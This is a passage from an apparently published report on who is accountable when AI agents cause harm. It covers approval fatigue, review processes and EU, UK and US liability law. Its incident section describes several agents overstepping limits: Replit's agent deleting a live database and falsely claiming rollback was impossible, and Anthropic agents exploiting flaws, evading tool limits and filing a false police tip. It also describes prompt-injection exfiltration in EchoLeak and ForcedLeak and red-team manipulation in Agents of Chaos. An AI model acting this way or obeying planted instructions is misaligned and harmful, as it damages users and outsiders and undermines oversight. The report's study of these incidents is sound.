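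Someone who approves the agent's actions one by one is much more exposed. Suppose the retailer responds to the late refunds by having a support worker approve every ticket. At 208 tickets an hour, one worker would have about 17 seconds for each. When a thief's refund got through, the log would name the worker as the approver, even though the worker had not chosen the pace, the agent or the information on the screen. Colleagues who no longer decide refunds themselves may also lose the skill to judge them, a risk that IMDA covers in more detail in version 1.5.

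### What people approve

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The widely repeated figure that users approve 93% of these requests comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention, but it doesn't claim that users approved the requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a higher figure of 97%.

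Neither percentage proves that users were careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve exactly that 97%. The share of dangerous requests that people stop is a more useful number.

To measure how often people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

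Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The support worker would reach 50 requests in less than 15 minutes.

The testers worked in an artificial project, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run for longer. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands on average, so people with more at stake could do several times better and still miss most of them. At that rate, support staff would stop about seven of 50 wrong refunds a day. They might do much better, because a refund is easier to understand than a computer command, but the retailer would have to run its own test to find out.

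Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

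Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company may therefore have an approval policy that its staff no longer follow.

If about 95% of people would miss a dangerous request after 50 harmless ones, disciplining the person who missed it will not prevent the next failure. The agent's owner should answer for the approval process, because the owner can change the number of requests and what each one shows. An approver can fairly be held responsible for a narrower task, such as reading a dozen unusual cases a day with the order records at hand and the authority to reject them.

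### Supervising without approving everything

People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

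Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to check, since an engineer can run it before release. Anthropic concedes that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A more basic problem with the refund agent is that nobody watches it handle tickets.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. According to Anthropic, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always stop at the right moments. These questions would probably not have prevented the late refunds, because a moving email about illness makes the wrong answer look right without making the request unclear.

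### Plan review

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently give plans more thought. But a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the higher rate does not mean that people catch danger 13 times as often. Anthropic adds that plan review works only if plans are short enough to read, which will be harder to ensure as agents take on longer tasks.

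A single refund is too small to need a plan, but the retailer could apply the idea to groups of refunds. Each evening, the agent could list the late returns it wanted to pay as exceptions, with the reasons and the total. Thirteen hardship claims totaling 1,950 dollars would look suspicious when listed together, even though a single claim would not.

### Approval for actions that are hard to undo

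Another proposal is to require human approval only for irreversible or high-stakes actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so for most agents this rule would cause few interruptions. However, IMDA counts payments as irreversible, and the refund agent's job is to make payments. If IMDA's list is read literally, a person would have to approve every refund.

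IMDA also gives the example of requiring approval only above a set amount. The late refunds were 150 dollars each, so a threshold of 151 dollars would have let all 400 through. A thief would also soon learn to stay below it. IMDA's category of atypical behaviour fits the problem better. If every refund after the return deadline went to a person, the reviewer would see the 13 late returns a day plus the genuine faults, and could spend several minutes on each. The retailer could also hold payments for a day, which would make them easier to cancel.

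Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, decides which actions need approval by scoring each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the riskiest 10%. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a selection of the requests the agent handled without an engineer. Two weeks between audits suits password resets, but about 180 late refunds could go out in that time.

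Approvers also need requests they can understand and check. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification from the approver when the risk is high. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language. For refunds, the screen should show the purchase date, the deadline and the warehouse scan, taken directly from the retailer's records. A summary by the agent would be less useful, because an agent that has been deceived will repeat the false story persuasively. For much the same reason, Anthropic hides Claude's own messages from the model that checks Claude's actions.

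### Audits of the approvers

IMDA also wants companies to check whether human oversight still works. It suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, and looking for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from others'. Very few rejections or very fast decisions may mean that people are approving actions without properly reviewing them.

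A low rejection rate could mean that the approver is inattentive or that few refunds are wrong, though. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a perfect approver rejects 1% and an inattentive one rejects almost none, and it could take hundreds of decisions to tell them apart. The retailer would learn more by repeating Anthropic's experiment on its own staff. It could add fake refunds containing known errors to the queue, block them from being paid, and count how many the staff caught. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, an approver who caught 60 in a row would probably be missing fewer than 5%. The retailer should include some fakes late in the shift, when attention is lowest.

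If the results are poor, the owner should first reduce the workload or improve the screen, since a replacement approver would face the same conditions. IMDA also recommends that systems refuse an action by default when no approver is available. For the refund agent, this would cause little inconvenience, because a customer with a late return can wait until Monday.

The retailer could also replace the approver with an automatic check, as Anthropic has done with auto mode. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. If a check on refunds had the same error rates, about eight of the 50 wrong refunds a day would still go out, and the check would stop about 20 correct ones. The head of customer service would have to decide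 whether those numbers were acceptable and find staff to help the 20 customers.

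## What incidents show about who could have prevented the harm

The retailer's losses are hypothetical, but several companies have reported real incidents with agents since 2025. For each one, we can ask who could have prevented the harm, and whether the same party noticed it, repaired it and paid for it.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service in which customers describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, used it for what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the company's entire live production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to SFist (2025), the agent disregarded clear instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

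Those instructions worked only as long as the model followed them. Replit could have used a stronger control by keeping the agent's development work in a separate database, where no command could reach the live records. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that the company then started separating development and live databases automatically, improved its recovery system and began developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

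Lemkin could also have prevented the loss by keeping live data out of an experiment. The Stack seems to take this view in its headline, where it describes the "vibe coding CEO" as deleting the database. Both criticisms are fair, but when the vendor separates live data, it also protects customers who don't know about the danger, and people who build software by describing it are less likely to know.

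After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. In a later post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. A customer who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on the data, so instructions for recovering from an agent's mistake should not come from the agent. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, still refers to "permanent data loss", so counts based on such records need checking.

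### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this data by sending a single email with planted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls the flaw "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to do anything for the attack to work, and reports that Microsoft finished its patch in May. Aim Labs published its findings in June under the name EchoLeak.

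Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Such attacks become possible whenever a system can read private data, take in text from strangers and send data out.

Removing any one of those conditions would have stopped the leak, but the vendor chooses most of them in a finished product. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* traces the exposure to Copilot's default settings. A customer's CISO could have reduced the possible loss by limiting which files Copilot could read, but could not have repaired the product. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*,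 Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to act.

Customers had more to do after ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. Companies use Agentforce to build agents that work with their sales and customer records. The security company Noma found that a stranger could put instructions into a company's online enquiry form, and an agent would later read them and send customer data to an outside address. Salesforce had a list of permitted addresses, but ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that the list included expired domains, which an attacker could take over.

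Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had fixed it by 8 September. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* says the company re-secured the expired domain and stopped agents from sending data to untrusted addresses. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the new block as a defence "after a successful prompt injection". The block therefore limits the damage without relying on the model to recognise the attack, an approach that supporters of the platform owner recommend.

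Customers still had to search their existing sales records for planted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* also advises them to set strict limits on tool calls. An application team could have prevented the leak by denying customer records to any agent that read the public form, but that would have made the agent much less useful. In CoSAI's invented chatbot leak, four parties are accountable, but in these two cases the vendor could have closed the leak on its own.

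Outside researchers, not the customers' security staff, found both flaws. Aim and Noma sold AI security, so they benefited from the publicity. But Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed the flaws were real by fixing them.

### Anthropic's agents on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on its own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

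- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using shortened web addresses to evade the limits of a tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the reported behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

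The report covers internal use as well as tests, which makes it a rare first-hand account of a company's trouble with agents in its own operations. Anthropic both supplied and deployed the model, so it could not blame an outside supplier. Companies that only deploy agents have little reason to publish such reports.

The best-documented case comes from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, written as if by a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

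An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to the Philadelphia police through their website. Anthropic could have prevented this more reliably by blocking form submissions in the model's environment or testing on copies of websites. According to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on 7 October. The police hadn't noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police's own spam filter limited the harm more than any of Anthropic's controls did. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

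Anthropic shut down the test process, added a validation step for future tests and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It is also changing how it trains its models. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks more precise tasks might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that vague tasks come up every day in real use, which would also be a problem for an application team that relied on precise instructions.

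More serious incidents had already come to light that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions for the tests, which an outside partner had built, described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Either Anthropic or the partner could probably have prevented the break-ins by checking the connection.

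Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests it believed might have had internet access. It missed some tests that did have access, so it did not find a January incident until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The delay supports the argument for a central inventory of agents, because investigators can miss an incident if they don't know which agents were online.

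### The experiment in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke failures in six agents in a laboratory. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and permission to run any command. Each also had a human owner with administrative control over it.

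Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents mostly resisted, for example by refusing to forge an email's sender. The researchers wanted to show that such failures could happen, not measure how often they do, so the paper gives no failure rate for agents in general.

Many of the failures took no technical skill. One researcher who did not own the agent claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine unrelated to the request. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. Ten emails with large attachments overloaded an owner's mail server. Another researcher planted a set of rules that outsiders could edit, and the agent shared the link to them with a second agent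 without being asked.

The paper bases its discussion of blame on a case in which a researcher who did not own the agent told it a made-up password, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails and eventually proposed resetting its whole email account. After the researcher approved this twice, the agent wiped the email software's setup on its own machine. It reported that the password was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. The owner had to reinstall the software.

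Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the OpenClaw developers who allowed unrestricted commands, or the model provider whose training left the agent open to persuasion. They also consider whether the deploying organisation is responsible. Elsewhere they reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions, which excludes the agent. In a poll described in SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of an expert panel took a similar view, agreeing that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers.

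The paper leaves the question open, partly because psychologists study how people assign blame, philosophers study how they should, and legal scholars study how courts do. The agents' design also makes responsibility hard to assign, because the agents could not reliably verify who was giving an instruction or whose interests came first, and they tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent. Although an agent's instructions named its owner, the software did not enforce the owner's authority. The cause is even harder to trace when one agent's message triggers another agent's action.

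A company can ask the narrower question of who could most easily have prevented the damage. In the email case, it was whoever set up the agent, because they let it run any command but gave it no way to delete an individual message. A check outside the model could have required the owner to log in before any destructive command ran. The researchers deliberately left out such protections, but in a company the application team would choose the tools and the platform owner would enforce the check.

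### Who had control and who paid

| Case | Who could best have prevented it | Who noticed it | Who repaired it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Replit | The customer | The customer recovered the data, and Replit changed its product | The customer, with a refund offered |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | Outside researchers | Microsoft | Microsoft, with no known victims |
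| ForcedLeak | Salesforce, and in part its customers | Outside researchers | Salesforce | Salesforce, and customers who checked their records |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic, after 72 days | Anthropic | Anthropic and the police |
| Email reset in *Agents of Chaos* | Whoever set up the agent | The owner | The owner | The owner |

In the four commercial cases, the company with the most effective control also corrected its product or process and publicly explained the failure. Others still bore some of the harm. A refund would not restore the time Lemkin lost, and the Philadelphia police had to trace a tip they had not asked for.

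The harm can be even clearer when it falls on people outside the arrangement. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. That customer controlled neither the assistant nor the booking system. The agency advises users to approve an agent's actions, and developers to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly, but it does not say who should compensate the customer.

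In another case, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said Hugging Face would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). None of the incidents described here seems to have led to a ruling like the one that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer.

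In the table, the platform owner, especially an outside vendor, appears best placed to have prevented the harm, but the table contains only five cases, chosen because they became public. Researchers have a reason to publicise a flaw in a product with many customers, whereas a retailer that finds 400 late refunds will probably correct the problem quietly. Nobody reports the attacks that an application team prevented by leaving out a tool. The sample therefore probably exaggerates the vendors' share of failures and understates what customers' own teams can do. Much of the evidence about causes and damage also comes from vendors, including Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak and Anthropic's description of its incidents as minor.

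### Whether one owner would have changed the result

Naming an owner would not have been enough to prevent most of these incidents. Every agent in *Agents of Chaos* had an owner, but strangers could still direct it. Lemkin effectively owned the agent at SaaStr and had given it explicit instructions, but it could still reach the live database. Both cases support SmarterArticles' warning that knowing whom to call is different from knowing who was in control.

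An owner with real authority could have done more. At SaaStr, the owner could have refused to connect live data until the vendor had separated the databases. At a company using Agentforce, the owner could have asked why an agent that read strangers' messages also had access to customer records. With EchoLeak, the owner at a customer company could have limited the damage but would have had to wait for Microsoft to fix the flaw.

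Ownership might have helped more with detection. In one of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, a researcher pressed an agent for more than an hour to leave the chat server, until it agreed. Its owner reversed this with a single message, but only after noticing what had happened. Anthropic controlled the test that produced the false police tip and still took ten weeks to find it. If one person had been required to read a sample of the submitted forms every week, the company might have found the tip in July. With standing permission to contact anyone affected, that person could also have told the police immediately, rather than nine days after Anthropic found the tip.

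## Whom law and contracts hold answerable

Someone harmed by a company's software rarely knows which team built it, and the law seldom requires them to find out. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week and didn't get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

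Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or a total of 812.02 with interest and fees.

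This was a small-claims decision about wrong information, and it does not bind other courts. Nobody attacked the chatbot, and it did not pay anyone. Air Canada never explained what kind of program it was. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it was probably much simpler than the refund agent.

The reasoning also leaves companies more room to defend themselves than the result suggests. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to have failed to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate. That is easy to show when a chatbot contradicts the company's own webpage. It would be harder if the retailer had run 15,000 tests without a failure and the agent then misinformed one customer. Rivers did not have to decide how much testing is enough. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but failed to produce them, and a company that did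 produce its terms might at least have had an argument.

The retailer would be in much the same position as Air Canada if the refund agent promised a customer a late refund and an employee then refused to pay it. The 400 late refunds are different, because the retailer lost its own money and no outsider has a claim. If the agent sent one customer's address to another, primary responsibility under European data protection law would fall on the company that decides why and how to use the data, which is again the retailer.

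### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The retailer is probably both, because it built the agent for its own use. If it had bought a finished agent, the vendor would be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer. The AI company has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act gives the application team and the platform team no separate status.

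The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and insurance. Handling refunds does not count as high-risk, but the retailer must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Cooley confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

If the retailer later lets the agent judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the agent could become a high-risk system. Under *Article 25*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a company that changes an existing system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

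In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus spelled out that the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer should look for such a sentence before it gives a purchased agent new work.

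Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with their model and tool suppliers that specify what information and technical access the suppliers will give them. These agreements would legally require suppliers to provide some of the evidence that CoSAI wants them to provide voluntarily. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

The EU's AI Act does not make clear when a change of model counts as a "substantial modification", which matters for a product whose supplier may replace the model every few months. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

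The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. A deployer must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

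If these duties applied to the refund agent, relying on the support worker with 17 seconds per ticket would be a poor way to meet them. That worker might be competent to judge a refund, but would lack the time to do so and the authority to stop the agent.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the date for systems such as hiring and credit tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

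### Software as a product

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's revised product liability directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines "product" to include software, a point long disputed under the previous directive. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* extend this to software that runs in the cloud, and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

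To hold a manufacturer liable, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A company that tested its agent thoroughly could therefore still have to pay, although the same tests might have protected it from liability in a case like Moffatt's. The company could still dispute that the agent was defective, because defectiveness depends on how much safety people were entitled to expect.

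Several companies in the chain can also be liable. According to the European Parliament's summary, the maker of a defective component is liable too if the manufacturer controlled the component's integration into the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is also liable. An importer may have to pay when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The manufacturer remains liable after an attack if a defect in the product let the attacker in.

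Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data. A family whose AI assistant deleted their photographs might have a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover an air fare, and the retailer could not use it to recover 60,000 dollars from a supplier.

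Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Jahangir notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when agents do harm during testing, before they go on sale. The Philadelphia police tip was a mild example of such harm.

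Lawmakers disagree about whether to try again to pass AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." This is a fair reply to the view that liability holds back innovation, but the new directive already covers that kind of harm, and an agent that loses someone's savings is a harder case.

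### Boards and named managers

The rules so far apply to companies. A few others also apply to the people who run them, mostly in essential services and finance.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It also covers online marketplaces, but not ordinary retailers. Management bodies must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training themselves. National law must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches of these rules. For the most important organisations, authorities can, as a last resort, seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from managerial work. NIS2 has no special rules for AI agents, but an agent connected to a hospital's records is part of the systems the hospital's board must protect.

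DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. It gives the management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and a bank that buys a service from a supplier stays fully responsible for complying with the rules. Unusually, DORA also affects how firms organise themselves, because most must assign oversight of technology risk to a sufficiently independent control function, separate from both operations and internal audit. This gives the three lines model legal force. A European bank could let its application team run a refund agent, but someone outside that team would also have to check it.

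Britain goes furthest in assigning responsibility to individuals. Under its Senior Managers regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can act against a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, 81,620 pounds. TSB had moved its customers to a new IT system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulator found that Abarca had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who launches an AI agent because the vendor calls it secure would be taking a similar risk, although the TSB case did not involve AI.

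The British regime resembles the proposal to name one owner for each agent, but it has penalties, unlike Singapore's voluntary framework. The "reasonable steps" test also gives managers some protection against the moral crumple zone. A manager who asked for tests, read the results and was overruled has a defence, at least if they kept written evidence.

### American bank examiners and agents

For 15 years, US banks worked with SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It covered models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The regulators expected people who had not built a model to test and challenge it.

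The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April, together with parallel documents from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies said they planned to ask the industry for information about AI.

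An article in American Banker criticized this for leaving bankers to sort out agents by themselves. It cited a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. Hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, so the percentage may make the number of cases seem larger than it is. The insurance gaps are the more practical worry for a bank about to let an agent move money.

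Regulators have since paid more attention. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with banking regulators' efforts to contain AI risks. On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the administration's new name for AI, announced a framework for bank examiners.

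The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out. The OCC (2026) advises examiners in the framework that a bank may rate an agent's risk by the consequences of failure, how much power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that standard, the refund agent deserves more scrutiny than a much more advanced program that summarises contracts.

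One of the six pillars of the OCC's supervisory framework covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and use-case owners. The law firm adds that the framework sets no enforceable requirements or new expectations. Banks now know what an examiner is likely to ask about an agent, but they still have no binding rule on who should own it.

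### What a supplier's contract is worth

A company that has paid for an agent's mistake may want its supplier to share the loss. Whether the supplier must usually depends on the contract, and business customers get less protection in contracts than consumers do.

Suppliers have offered customers the most protection against copyright claims. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave paying business customers an indemnity, which is a conditional promise to defend them against claims that a model's output infringed copyright. These indemnities are useful to a publisher, but they would not cover a retailer whose agent sent a refund to the wrong person, because that mistake does not involve copyright.

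ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent. A supplier can defend such a term by arguing that it didn't choose the agent's task or grant its permissions. That defence is weaker when the loss comes from a flaw in the supplier's own product, such as the one behind EchoLeak.

Business software contracts also commonly cap what the supplier can owe, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer pays the AI company five cents a ticket for 5,000 tickets a day, its fees come to about 91,000 dollars a year. A cap at that level would cover the 60,000 dollars of late refunds, but only if the retailer could show that the supplier had broken the contract. That is doubtful when the model simply approved refunds for customers who told it a sad story. The cap would cover less than a tenth of the million dollars that an attacker could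 take in a day if the platform had no daily limit.

Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost sales while the agent is switched off. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for security failures, but a mid-sized retailer will probably have to accept the standard terms. The retailer would do better to focus on the daily payment limit, which it can set without anyone's consent.

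A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. Under the product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot use contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person, so a supplier protected from its customer's claims may still have to compensate a third party.

### Developer, operator or both

These rules combine three ways of assigning liability: to the developer of an AI system, to the operator that uses it, or to both. The main argument for each is about which party it would give a reason to prevent the harm.

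Developer liability suits a flaw that many customers share. Suppose a vendor sells an agent to 1,000 retailers, and a flaw costs each of them $10,000 a year, or $10 million in total. The vendor could fix it for $1 million. It will make the repair if it is liable for the losses, but if the customers bear them, it gains from the repair only if enough customers notice the flaw and threaten to leave.

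If suppliers cover the losses, operators may become careless. A retailer that could charge its supplier for every bad refund would have little reason to lower the refund limit or hire someone to review unusual cases. The supplier would then have to raise its price for everyone, including careful customers, or forbid risky uses.

Operator liability puts the cost on the company that chose the agent's task, tools and limits, and that saves money by using it. It also helps the injured person, who usually knows which company they dealt with but not who supplied the model. Moffatt would have found it much harder to sue whoever wrote Air Canada's chatbot. But operators can't repair a model, and a small operator may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone.

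Shared liability keeps both parties interested, although splitting the bill can weaken each one's incentive. A precaution is worth taking if its cost c is less than the harm H that it prevents. A party that bears only a share s of the harm will pay for the precaution itself only if

c < s × H

Suppose a better payment check would cost the retailer 6,000 dollars a year and prevent the whole loss of 10,000. The check is worth buying overall, but a retailer that bears half the loss would save only 5,000 and so would not buy it. The supplier could offer to pay part of the cost, but few suppliers will negotiate this with each of 1,000 customers.

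Courts can avoid the problem by making whoever skipped a reasonable precaution pay in full. But they then have to decide which precautions were reasonable for software that nobody can test completely, the question that Rivers did not need to answer.

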